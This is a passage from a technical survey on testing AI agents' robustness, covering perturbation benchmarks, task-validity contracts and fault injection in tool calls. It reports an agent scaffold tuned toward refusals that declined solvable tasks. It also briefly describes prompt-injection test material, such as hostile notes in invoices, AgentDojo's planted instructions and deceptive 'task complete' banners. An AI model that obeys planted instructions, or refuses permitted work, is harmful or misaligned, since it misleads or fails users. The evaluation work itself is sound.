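Even when Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on a variant, it used on average 73% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, than in a successful clean run. The median hardly changed, so the increase came from a few very long runs. Successful runs used the most tokens when tool contracts were incorrect. Rewriting a tool's description also lowered Hunyuan's success rate by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool. A plausible reason is that a false description causes no error message. But each figure comes from only 19 variants, so the drops are net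 losses of four tasks and one task.

### Damage to requests, tool lists and tool outputs

AgentRobustBench and ToolRobustBench test one tool call at a time, whereas an agent makes many in a run. Zhou and colleagues applied their 22 kinds of change to the 199 seeds to produce 3,522 variants, and tested 21 models, most of them small open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for every model. Duplicate tools typically lowered it by 10 to 20 points, failed tool calls by about 30, and changes to cost and speed information by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust. For example, LoopTool-32B lost 50.9 points on the cost and speed variants, while its 8-billion-parameter version lost 42.9.

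The 40-point loss is hard to interpret because some of these variants also change the task. One published example adds "Please use a cost-effective option" to the request. Another adds a tool called `mut_type.find` to the list and makes it the correct answer, although the original answer, `mutation_type.find`, is still available. A model that makes the same choice as before fails. Variants with abbreviated names like this produced the largest losses in the category.

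Zhou and colleagues describe their results as a gap between simulation and reality. They linked every kind of change to a bug report on GitHub or a published study. In one report, OpenAI's agent software froze when two servers offered tools with the same name. Such reports are evidence that these problems occur, but not of how often they do. The study doesn't compare its results with failure rates in deployed systems, so the gap it measures is between clean and altered tests.

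For ToolRobustBench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 40 simple tools instead of editing an existing benchmark. They tested seven models on 48 seed tasks that used 16 of the tools. Average success fell from 97.9% on clean tasks to 91.8% with altered interfaces, 77.3% with altered requests, 68.8% with runtime problems and 45.5% with altered outputs.

AgentNoiseBench found similar results on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues added noise to tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, VitaBench, another benchmark of multi-turn tool use, and two sets of search questions. They tested 24 models and ran each task four times, which makes their scores steadier than AgentPerturb's. Success rates fell by an average of 20.8% in relative terms, and tool noise did more damage than user noise. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 72% with user noise and to 61% with tool noise. Wang and colleagues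 suggest that a model can often use general knowledge to work out what a garbled request means, but has no other source for a missing tool result. Contradictory instructions were the most harmful kind of user noise, while ambiguous ones did little damage.

The 20.8% does not estimate the effect of ordinary noise, because the researchers repeatedly adjusted their noise generator's instructions to lower the performance of one model, OpenAI's o3, as far as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Oddly, o3 then had the smallest loss from tool noise on τ²-bench, falling from 70% to 57%.

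### Altering websites and apps

Many agents work through a browser or a phone screen instead of a list of tools, so a tester can alter what the screen shows. Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built *OpenApps*, a set of six simple apps, including a calendar, a shop and a map, whose appearance and content a tester can set in a text file. They gave seven agents 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, under eight variations that included a dark theme, a hard-to-read font and German text. Across more than 10,000 runs, the average success rate of one small model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the version of the apps.

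For three of the agents, results varied more than twice as much across versions of the app as within a single version, so repeated runs in one fixed version would have made these agents look far more dependable than they were. The dark theme hurt UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, but did not have the same effect on the others. Some variations contained deliberately deceptive text, such as a banner stating that the task was already complete. This is closer to an attack than to a redesign, so the widest ranges may overstate the effect of ordinary changes.

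A tester can also alter pages without touching the benchmark's code. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a proxy, a program that relays and can modify web traffic, between the agent and the website. They also ran the agents through the proxy with no faults to check that the proxy itself was not causing failures. On WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted sites, an agent using the now dated GPT-4o succeeded in 12.4% of tasks through the fault-free proxy, 5.3% with server errors and 3.7% with network errors. An instruction to refresh the page after an error raised success to 9.0% with server errors and 7.1% with network errors. On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, the same instruction raised success under network errors from 2% to 41%, almost the fault-free rate of 42%.

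SkillShift-Bench tests agents that save procedures, known as skills, from earlier tasks and reuse them. It has 355 tasks on three self-hosted systems, GitLab, Magento and WordPress, each in two versions or themes. Agents learned skills on one version and then attempted tasks on both. In each version, the pages were either left unaltered, given a different layout and underlying structure, or blocked by pop-up windows. Averaged over both versions and four methods of learning skills, success was 41.0% on unaltered pages, 35.2% on restructured pages and 18.7% with pop-ups. Moving to the other version also lowered success, from 53.7% to 41.8% for one method, ASI. A new version changes menus, addresses and layout together, so this comparison is realistic but cannot identify which change lowered success.

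The losses may also have little to do with skills. ASI used a saved skill only 0.16 times per task on average, and another method, WALT, only 0.09 times, so most of their failures under pop-ups must have come from ordinary browsing. Chen and colleagues report these usage figures alongside success rates, which makes the problem easy to spot.

### Writing edits and setting their strength

Rule-based edits take little compute, are repeatable and easy to inspect, and suit structural changes such as duplicating a tool. Language models write more natural paraphrases and distractions but can accidentally change the meaning. Zhou and colleagues used both methods, but for typos they had to use an older model, GPT-4o-mini, because stronger models tended to silently correct the typos or refuse to make them.

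In AgentPerturb, one model writes each edit and another reviews it. The instructions ban words such as "fake" and "trap" that would reveal the edit. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose what to alter, although it was also one of the ten models under test. It lost only 4.4% on APEX-Agents, but its 24.7% loss on Toolathlon was close to the average, so there is no consistent sign that this role gave it an advantage. A tester can avoid this risk by using a model that is not in the comparison.

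Benchmark designers also choose how strong to make each perturbation. ToolRobustBench scores each edit operator by how much information it destroys, and software checks before any model runs that the scores increase from the light version to the medium to the heavy. Average success fell from 86.9% with light changes to 72.4% with medium and 49.1% with heavy ones. Testing at several strengths shows whether an agent declines gradually or fails at the first disturbance, which testing at a single strength cannot show.

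Heavy changes can make a task impossible. The hardest subtype in ToolRobustBench removes evidence from a tool's output. Zheng and colleagues sampled 20 light and 20 heavy cases, and a human reviewer judged the answer at least partly recoverable from the output in all of the light cases but only 7 of the heavy ones. The seven models together solved one of the 48 heavy variants. Low scores at this level are weak evidence of poor robustness, and light or medium changes are usually more informative.

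Real disturbances often occur together, which is a reason to test changes in combination. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs, such as a contradictory request followed by conflicting evidence in the tool's output. With medium changes, average success was 44.8% for the pairs, compared with 62.1% for the more damaging change in each pair alone. With heavy changes, the figures were 20.0% and 29.2%. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that changes often worsen each other's effects.

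But two unrelated obstacles would also cause more failures than one. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time under one change and 50% under another, and the changes act independently, it should succeed about 40% of the time under both. A rough calculation from the published averages, assuming independence, predicts success rates of about 55% for the medium pairs and 21% for the heavy ones. The medium pairs did worse, which suggests an interaction, but the heavy pairs almost exactly matched the prediction. A tester therefore needs the results for each single change to interpret the results for a combination, so it makes sense to run the single changes first.

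### Generating fresh variants

A fixed set of variants, once published, can end up in training data just as the original tasks can. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* how well memorized actions can work in a fixed environment. They recorded successful runs by a leading model and wrote a script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the script succeeded in 71.1% of tasks and the model in 70.6%. On MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the script scored 41.5% and the model 32.7%.

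The script can beat its source because it needs only one success to copy. If a model completes a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This quantity, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is called pass@k. It differs from pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For p = 0.3 and k = 4, pass@k is about 76%. If the environment always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, replaying a recorded success will work every time, so the script's expected score on that task is also about 76%.

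D'Oro and colleagues then built DigiWorld, a set of 15 phone apps that can start each task with different data, a different visual theme and a different opening screen. There are more than 3.2 million configurations, and software checks in advance that each one is solvable. The script's score dropped to 6.9%, while the model scored 45.7%. The script still completed simple tasks such as logging out, where the button never moves. The researchers criticise OpenApps for lacking automatic solvability checks, since nobody can inspect thousands of generated versions by hand.

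The same idea works for Ana's task. A tester can write a template with slots for the customer, the city, the dates and the fares, and fill it with new values before each evaluation. The clean task and its variant must share those values, or a difference in results could come from the values instead of the edit. Saving the random seed that produced the values lets the tester recreate the pair later.

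Fresh values do not prevent a developer from training on the same kinds of change. Zhou and colleagues did this openly with a 3-billion-parameter model. Its score fell by 33.1 points on the cost and speed variants, compared with 45.0 for a version trained on clean tasks. With failed tool calls, it fell by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5. The training data contained no failed calls, so the second improvement is better evidence of general robustness. To detect this kind of improvement, a tester can keep a few types of change out of any published set.

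## Checking that a changed task is still the same task and can be solved

Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice from company A, and a tester edits the invoice to see whether the agent can handle untidy records. The agent pays company B, and the success check records a failure. If the edit added a confusing note, the agent made a mistake. But if it changed the payee from A to B, the agent correctly followed the invoice, and the result doesn't measure how it handles the original task.

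A tester can also make the opposite error and discard a good test. If the usual payment service is down but an approved backup can still pay A, the task is the same and an agent can complete it, although the steps that used to work now fail. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell these cases apart before any agent runs.

### Executable task contracts

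An executable task contract is a description of a task that software can check. The tester writes down what defines the task, which edits are allowed and what counts as completing it. Software then checks four things about each variant:

1. It is well-formed, with every field that the environment needs.
2. It differs from the original only where the tester allowed edits.
3. It is the same task, with the same protected facts, relations and outcome.
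4. At least one accepted plan still reaches the original outcome.

Let z be the original task, including its request, starting state and tools, and let z′ be the variant. With ∧ meaning "and", the full rule is

Valid(z → z′) = K(z, z′) ∧ L(z, z′) ∧ SameTask(z, z′) ∧ F(z, z′)

K and L are the first two checks. The other two are

SameTask(z, z′) ⇔ P(z′) = P(z) ∧ R(z′) = R(z) ∧ Q(z′) ≡ Q(z)

F(z, z′) ⇔ some plan π in Π, carried out on z′, achieves Q(z)

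P stands for the protected facts, R for the protected relations, Q for the authorized outcome and Π for the set of accepted plans. F uses Q(z), the authorized outcome of the original task, so changing what counts as success cannot make a variant pass.

For the invoice, the protected facts are the amount and currency, the protected relation is its link to payee A, and the accepted plans are the main and backup payment routes. The table applies the checks to six edits under a contract that allows changes to notes and routes.

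| Edit | Failed check | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a note that tells the agent to pay B | None | Yes |
| Disable the main route but keep the backup | None | Yes |
| Put an instruction in a field that is off limits | Permitted edit | No |
| Change the payee from A to B | Same task | No |
| Delete a required field | Well-formed | No |
| Disable every approved route | Solvable | No |

The misleading note is a valid test however badly the agent responds, because the correct payee is still A.

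In Ana's case, the protected facts would include the times and fares of the two Thursday-morning flights, and the protected relation would be that the booking belongs to her. Renaming `dep_date` to `departure_day` is valid if the software compares the dates and not the field names. Adding a $150 flight would be invalid because it would change the correct outcome.

The tester also has to decide whether to accept a plan that cancels Ana's booking and makes a new one. Shahriyar and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by judging 192 variants under three contracts. A contract that accepted only the main route admitted 64, and one that also accepted the backup admitted 80. A deliberately careless contract that ignored the recipient admitted 128, including 48 that changed or added a recipient. A contract makes the definition of a task explicit, but it does not show whether the definition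 is right. Contracts also suit payments and bookings better than open-ended work such as writing a report.

### Text similarity

A simpler rule, which doesn't require a contract for each task, is to accept any edit that leaves the text close to the original. Software compares the two versions as numerical vectors and rejects the variant if the distance between them exceeds a threshold.

Shahriyar and colleagues compared this rule with contracts on 64 tasks in email, payments, calendars and access control. Each task had 28 versions, including harmless edits, hostile notes, and substitutions such as a new payee. Four small open models ran every version under two prompts, producing 14,336 stored runs. The researchers scored the same runs under each rule, so the scores could differ only because the rules admitted different variants.

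They set each threshold to accept 95% of the harmless edits made to a separate set of tasks. Across four embedding models, the programs that produce the vectors, the thresholds accepted 75–100% of the edits that changed the task and rejected 24–45% of the valid hostile notes. A much stricter threshold rejected all 640 valid notes and still accepted 32 of the 128 substitutions.

Adding a paragraph about Ana's holiday changes the text more than replacing "Thursday" with "Friday", but only the replacement changes which flight she needs. Small edits can also accumulate. If a chain of edits leads from an invoice that names A to one that names B, and every edit is within the threshold for text distance, at least one of those edits changed the payee.

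The choice of rule affected the results. Under one threshold, hostile edits appeared to succeed against the model Mistral on all 64 tasks. Adding the contract to the threshold reduced the count to 26, because every apparent success on the other 38 tasks came from a substitution. The study's summary emphasizes this drop, but the threshold also excluded valid notes. With the contract alone, the count was 48, which is the fairer comparison with 64. For another model, Qwen2.5, the count was 64 under every rule, so a tester who looked only at the number of affected tasks would not have noticed the invalid variants.

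The experiment shows that textual similarity is a poor guide to whether two tasks are the same. These percentages do not measure how often similarity rules fail in practice, because the researchers wrote the substitutions themselves and treated the contract as correct by definition.

### Replaying a saved solution

Many benchmarks include a reference solution, a saved sequence of tool calls that completes the original task. A tester can replay it on a variant of the task without running a model. Shahriyar and colleagues tried this on 96 variants of 16 tasks. The tasks were small enough for software to search every possible plan, so they knew which variants were solvable.

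| Variant (16 of each) | Saved solution succeeds | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 |
| Harmless note added | 16 | 16 |
| Main route disabled | 0 | 16 |
| Main route renamed | 0 | 16 |
| Both routes disabled | 0 | 0 |
| Extra recipient now acceptable | 16 | 0 |

Replaying the saved solution failed on 32 variants that an agent could still complete by another route, and succeeded on 16 whose definition of success had changed. If the tester checks the result against the original outcome, a successful replay is good evidence that the variant can be solved, but a failed replay shows only that the saved steps no longer work.

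Even when a benchmark lets testers edit a field, the edit can change what the task is about and make a replay fail. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data agents read, one editable field is also a Slack channel's identifier. When Shahriyar and colleagues allowed edits to every editable field in the Slack tasks, 40 of 132 replays failed because the saved calls no longer pointed to the original channel.

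### Model reviewers, solver agents and people

Testers can combine several other checks, which differ in cost and in what they can establish.

| Check | What a pass supports | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model reads the edit | The edit looks fair | No proof that a solution exists | A model call or two |
| Solver agent with hints | A solution exists | Rejects some good variants | At least one full agent run |
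| Full test suite, for code | The program still works as before | Misses behaviour that no test covers | Computing time |
| Human review | The request, policy and answer agree | Reviewers miss errors and disagree | A person's time |

A study of existing benchmark tasks suggests that model reviewers, such as the one Xu and colleagues used for AgentPerturb, are better at catching flawed tasks than at recognizing sound ones. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify flawed tasks among tau-bench's 50 airline tasks. Their manual review had found 25. GPT-5 flagged 23 of these and 12 of the other 25, while Sonnet flagged 24 and 9. Unlike a reviewer of a new variant, the models had the transcript of a failed run to help them. The manual review also started from model-generated suggestions,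 which may have increased its agreement with the models.

A solver agent gives more direct evidence because it has to complete the task. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) developed this check in *A Matter of TASTE* for a system that generates new tasks for τ²-bench. The solver receives the tool calls of the correct solution in shuffled order, with some arguments blanked out. For Ana's task, one hint might be `change_booking(booking=????, flight=F58)`. The solver still has to find the missing details, put the steps in order and talk to the simulated customer, so the check tests whether the request contains enough information. The tester must make sure the hints do not restore anything the edit removed.

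Keren and colleagues tested the solver on existing τ²-bench tasks whose flaws they knew from a corrected edition. All the airline tasks that passed were sound, as were 97% of the retail tasks that passed. However, about 90% of the retail tasks were sound before any checking, so accepting all of them would have scored nearly as well. The published rates imply that about two of the nine flawed retail tasks passed. The solver also rejected 25% of the sound airline tasks and 17% of the sound retail tasks. Generating, hardening and checking a new task cost about $2.50 in total, so the check is cheap.

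The rejected tasks are probably not a random sample, because a solver is most likely to fail on the hardest variants. A tester who discards every variant the solver fails will therefore underestimate how much agents' performance degrades. People can review the rejected variants to limit this bias. Keren and colleagues did a similar check after testing their agents. They examined by hand the 15 generated tasks that no agent had solved and found that all 15 were valid.

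For code, the tester can run the project's full test suite on the edited repository before the agent starts. Swapping two lines, for example, is harmless if neither depends on the other, but can break the program if one does. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), which pairs harmless and harmful edits of this kind, found that models are unreliable at judging whether two pieces of code are equivalent, so a model's review can't replace running the tests. The request may need editing too. When *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), a study of tools that revise code in response to review comments, renamed a variable in the code, it also renamed it in the comment.

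Human review finds errors that automatic checks miss. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) replayed reference solutions for its customer-service tasks with emotional customers and used a model to settle unclear cases. It also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction. Chen and colleagues checked by hand that the scorer for SkillShift-Bench rejected near misses, such as a completed form that the agent never saved.

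Human reviewers also miss errors. *SALUS* (2026) examined 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. BIRD's maintainers had left 47 of these 68 tasks unchanged when they updated the benchmark after their own manual review.

### When an edit removes information

Leaving Thursday out of Ana's message keeps the task the same, because she can supply the day when the agent asks. But if the tester deletes every Thursday-morning flight, the agent can't reach the original outcome. The right response is then to tell Ana that her request is impossible, so this is a different task and needs its own scoring rule.

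In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) built 96 such blocked tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and another 96 from τ²-bench's retail tasks. One task is to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. To pass, the agent must identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, and formally decline for the right reason. Of 64 Terminal-Bench tasks, an agent using GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 but met every requirement in only 26. Scoring only whether the agent identified the obstacle would have about doubled its pass rate.

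An agent that declines everything would get a perfect score on blocked tasks, so the researchers kept the solvable originals as a control. They also automatically tuned the agent's scaffold to raise its score on blocked retail tasks alone. On new tasks, the agent's score on blocked tasks stayed at 8 of 32, while its score on solvable tasks fell from 19 of 32 to 9. Each task was run only once, but the drop is large enough to show the danger of rewarding only refusals. Testers should report results on blocked tasks separately, because degradation compares two versions of a task that both have a solution.

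### Edits that agents undo or never see

A variant can pass every check and still be a poor test if the edit looks artificial. The catalogue in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) includes double negations, conditions that are always true, and blocks of code that never run. These edits don't change what the program does, so the original success check still applies, but programmers rarely write such code on purpose.

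*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that agents were much better at identifying and removing fixed transformations, such as loop unrolling, than transformations taken from real repositories. An agent that removes an artificial edit is effectively working on the original task, so its success may be weak evidence of how it would handle more natural changes. Testers can reduce this problem by copying changes from real project histories and customer messages.

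It is less clear whether agents usually notice edits outside code. Xu and colleagues audited 30 failed runs and found that the agent never suspected that anyone had altered its instructions, context or tools. But they audited only failures, so they would have missed any run in which the agent noticed the edit and worked around it. To find such runs, a tester needs to read some successful ones too.

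Sometimes the agent never encounters the edit. In Shahriyar and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, the inserted text reached the model in only 1,089 of 2,592 cases. The other runs still measure how often the agent completes its work in that environment, but not how it responds to the inserted text.

### Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing

Some customer-service tasks test whether an agent refuses a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The database should end unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately scores 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty run passes five of 115 retail tasks.

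This flaw matters more for robustness tests than for ordinary benchmarks, because disturbances often make agents give up. If every airline tool stopped responding, an agent that quit at once would still score 38%. If the same agent scored 80% without the disturbance, the tester would report a drop of 42 points, although the agent had stopped working entirely.

Testers can find these tasks by running an empty agent on every task. Where it passes, the tester can extend the success check, for example by requiring the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer that it cannot give a refund. If the tester does not extend the check, they should leave the task out or report it separately. Excluding these tasks can drastically change the results of weak agents. When Shahriyar and colleagues did so in their AgentDojo results, Mistral had no clean successes left in banking.

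### When the original task is already wrong

Even a correct edit leaves any flaws in the original task in place. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems and links to a cleaned set containing the other 26. *SABER*, an Amazon study by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), had already identified many of the flaws. Kirgis and colleagues' manual review found 25 flawed tasks, including nine where the answer key conflicts with the airline's policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. In one task, the tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price. The Princeton and Amazon reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, so there is little doubt that the problem is widespread, but some cases remain a matter of judgment.

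*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench. A customer asks an agent to cancel two reservations, then asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent correctly answers $708. The answer key lists $1,628, which includes the two reservations just cancelled. The agent fails although it made every expected tool call and left the database in the right state.

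Impossible tasks hide degradation because the agent fails both the original and the variant, which registers as no change. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are impossible, and an agent's success rate on the rest falls from 80% on the originals to 60% on the variants. Its overall score falls from 40% to 30%, so the tester measures a drop of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

Removing flawed tasks can change scores substantially. When Kirgis and colleagues excluded their 25 flawed tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They interpret the rise as capability that the flaws had hidden. Part of it may instead come from how they selected the tasks. They began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are flawed. Testers can avoid this bias by deciding which tasks to exclude without looking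 at the scores.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. In the setup used for *Veritas* (2026), the reference solutions for 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks failed the tasks' own tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a revision of 28 Terminal-Bench tasks, 16 of which had instructions that did not match their tests. Adding the test's requirements to the instructions can repair such a mismatch, but it can also give away part of the solution. The maintainers more often changed the test to accept any correct answer. A robustness tester has to make the same repair in the clean task and its variants.

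The simplest remedy for faulty tasks in tau-bench is to start from a newer edition. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* reports more than 75 task fixes in the 2026 version, τ³-bench.

### An acceptance checklist

Before editing a task:

1. Run the reference solution in your own environment and confirm that it passes.
2. Run an empty agent and confirm that it fails.
3. Have a person check the answer key against the request and the policy.
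4. Write down the protected facts and relations, the outcome, the permitted edits and the accepted plans.

For each variant:

5. Check by software that the variant is well-formed and that only permitted parts have changed.
6. Confirm that the protected facts, relations and outcome are the same.
7. Replay the reference solution against the original outcome. If it fails, try another accepted plan or a solver agent with hints.
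8. If the edit removed information, decide whether the agent can recover it. If not, move the variant to a separate set of blocked tasks.
9. Run the empty agent again, and test the success check on a few near misses.
10. Have a person read a sample of every type of edit, along with the variants that the solver rejected.

Keep a record of the rejected variants and the reasons, so that others can see whether the checks removed mainly the hard ones.

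## Injecting faults into tool calls and model calls

A fault injector is software that intercepts messages on one of an agent's connections while the agent is working. It lets most of them through and alters, delays or drops the rest. When Ana's agent searches for flights, for example, the injector might return a timeout error instead of a list. The agent only has to repeat the search if it works again a moment later, but if it stays down, the agent has to find the flights another way or tell Ana that it can't move her booking.

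Published results range from no measurable harm after a single brief fault to average scores that fall by more than half. Much of the difference comes from how long the faults last and whether the scoring credits an agent for honestly reporting failure.

### Where the injector sits

Testers have placed injectors at three points on the path between the model, the scaffold and the tools.

| Position | Can imitate | Cannot imitate |
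|---|---|---|
| Around the tool function | A tool that crashes, hangs, responds slowly or returns wrong data | Problems in the connection between the scaffold and a remote tool |
| Proxy on the tool protocol | The same faults, for any agent that uses the protocol | Faults inside the tool's server, such as a half-finished database write |
| HTTP connection to the model | Server errors, rate limits, and empty, cut-off or garbled model replies | A tool that fails or returns bad data |

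*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes an early fault injector for agents. It wraps each tool function in a second function that can raise an error, wait, never return, or change the result. The agent and the tools need no changes. ChaosLLM works only with LangChain, a widely used library for building scaffolds, but Iannillo planned to move it to a shared protocol so that it could test agents built without LangChain.

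That protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server offers a list of tools. The client, on the agent's side, sends a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, and the server returns a result or an error. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP-Injector, a proxy that acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the real server, so the same injector can test scaffolds from different developers.

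AgentChaos (2026), an open-source package, modifies the code that sends web requests to the model, so that the scaffold receives an altered version of the model's reply. This tests a different part of the agent, because the model can read a tool's error and decide what to do, but the scaffold has to detect that the model's own reply was cut in half. AgentChaos can also corrupt a tool call inside the model's reply, so that Ana's agent searches for the wrong date, but it can't make the airline's search service fail.

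Multi-agent systems have more places to inject faults. The benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), for example, also injects them into the messages between agents and into guardrails, which are checks that block unsafe actions.

The wording and placement of an error also affect how an agent responds. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave open models the same feedback in different parts of the conversation and found that the placement changed whether they tried again. When a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, where scaffolds normally put it, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response. An injector should therefore copy the real service's error message and deliver it the same way, including the flag that MCP uses to mark a result as an error.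 Otherwise the test may measure how the agent responds to a message it would never receive in use.

### What a fault specification must contain

A tester has to decide in advance what fails, for how long, in which tools and at what point. For Ana's task, a specification might be:

```
fault:           error message "408 Request Timeout"
real call runs:  no
persistence:     transient (one call)
tools:           search_flights
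timing:          first call
seed:            17
```

The injector then handles every tool call as follows:

```
on each call (tool, args):
    n[tool] = n[tool] + 1
    fires = injection_on and tool in affected_tools
            and schedule.active(n[tool], rng)
    reply = none
    if not fires or fault.runs_real_call:
        reply = call_real_tool(tool, args)
    original = reply
    if fires:
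        reply = fault.apply(original)
    log(n[tool], tool, args, fires, fault, original, reply)
    return reply
```

**Whether the real call runs** is a setting testers can easily overlook. Suppose `change_booking` times out. If the injector blocked the request, Ana is still on the Tuesday flight and the agent should try again. If the airline made the change and only the confirmation got lost, trying again could charge her twice.

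Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured this danger by feeding pre-recorded model responses into several versions of a scaffold. In 200 trials where the scaffold crashed or received the same request again, the simpler versions repeated the action 117 times. A full version never did. Its safeguards included a fixed ID for each action, which let the target system reject repeats. Even with repeats rejected, the scaffold needed to check the target system after a crash to find out what had happened. When Xu turned off that check, the scaffold could not establish the outcome in any of 100 trials where the action had already taken effect.

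When MCP-Injector returns an error message, it skips the real call. The injector in *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), built for customer-service and function-calling benchmarks, does the same. So neither tests what an agent does when a change succeeds but the tool reports an error.

**Persistence.** In the pseudocode, a transient fault is active for one value of `n`, a permanent fault from some value onwards, and an intermittent fault in bursts determined by the random number generator. AgentChaos offers four patterns: a single failed call, which stands for a network glitch; failure on every call, for an expired access key; a 30% chance of failure on each call, for an unreliable connection; and failure on the first three calls followed by recovery, for a burst of rate limiting.

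**Affected tools and timing.** A fault in a tool that the agent never calls has no effect. Two of the fault types in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) affect a specific tool, which Kraishan chose from the tools in each task's reference solution. Those faults still fired in only 71% and 74% of runs. Kraishan also tried to inject faults in the middle of each task, but 42% of the faults that fired did so at the first or second step. Testers should therefore report both the planned and actual timing of faults. Leaving out runs without a fault can bias the results, because the agent's choices determine which runs remain.

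Two runs with the same saved seed can have different faults. MCP-Injector chooses faults based on both the seed and the agent's previous calls, so one extra search can change where every later fault occurs.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a workbench that uses a more controlled method. It records every tool reply in a clean run, then runs the agent again with the recorded replies and changes exactly one of them. If the agent makes a call that is not in the recording, that call goes to the real tool, so the tools should be read-only or belong to a test copy.

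AgentChaos stores the model's original reply next to the altered one and records whether a fault fired. Testers can then distinguish an agent that kept working despite a fault from one that never encountered a fault. The agent must not have access to these records, because they would reveal that the error is artificial.

The tester should also include a pass-through condition, in which the agent runs through the injector with all faults turned off. Iannillo and colleagues compared such runs with runs without the proxy and found no significant difference in 18 tests, after correcting for the number of tests. The proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per tool call. In one of six combinations of scaffold and model, scores were 0.27 to 0.45 points lower out of 10 with the proxy, so they could not rule out a slight effect there. Kraishan's injector runs self-tests on every task before data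 collection, for example checking that each fault fires exactly once and that corrupting a reply leaves the environment unchanged.

### Choosing a realistic mix of faults

Iannillo and colleagues based the mix of faults in MCP-Injector on public bug reports, whereas most injectors use faults that their designers consider plausible. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 active MCP server projects on GitHub and up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each. After filtering, 57,240 discussion threads remained. GPT-4o sorted each thread by the kind of failure and how persistent it was, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads to check the method.

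About three-quarters of the threads, 42,411, did not describe a failure. The mix comes from the 13,824 threads with both a clear kind of failure and a clear persistence. The chance of injecting a given combination equals its share of those threads:

probability = threads with that combination / 13,824

For example, 9,075 threads described a permanent error message, so that fault has a probability of about 65.6%. Of the faults in the mix, 91.3% are permanent, 8.0% are intermittent and 0.75% are transient. By type, 71.2% are error messages, 19.1% are wrong or malformed data, and 9.7% are delays or hangs.

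GitHub bug reports underrepresent brief faults, because a developer whose request times out once will usually try again and forget about it, while a tool that fails every time gets reported. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call the result a stress profile. The shares also cover only reported failures, so they don't measure how many tool calls fail in practice. A company could apply the same formula to its own logs to get a mix that fits its tools better.

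The researchers also had to choose several settings by hand, including a 30-second delay for slow replies. Under their schedule, intermittent faults fired much less often than the bug reports implied. After the injector chose such a fault, each call had at most a 10% chance of failing, and half of the runs under faults made no more than two tool calls. Intermittent faults therefore fired only six times in the whole experiment, which would have been hard to notice without the log.

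### What MCP-Injector measured

Iannillo and colleagues used 25 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, with one MCP server per task. They tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three scaffolds: LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the benchmark's own. They ran each combination of task, model and scaffold three times without the proxy, three times with the proxy in pass-through mode and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. A language model graded the answers, and unfinished runs received zero.

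The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 in pass-through mode to 3.23 with faults. Between 88% and 97% of runs with faults still ended with an answer, compared with 95% to 100% in pass-through mode. Among tasks that finished under both conditions, the score fell by 57%, nearly as much as the overall drop of 60%, so the decline came mainly from worse answers rather than unfinished runs.

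The drop is less surprising given how the injector applied permanent faults. It chose a fault at the first tool call, and if the fault was permanent, every later call to any tool failed in the same way. Of the 1,905 faults that fired, 1,896 were permanent. In most of these runs, the agent had no working tool throughout, so neither retrying nor switching tools could help.

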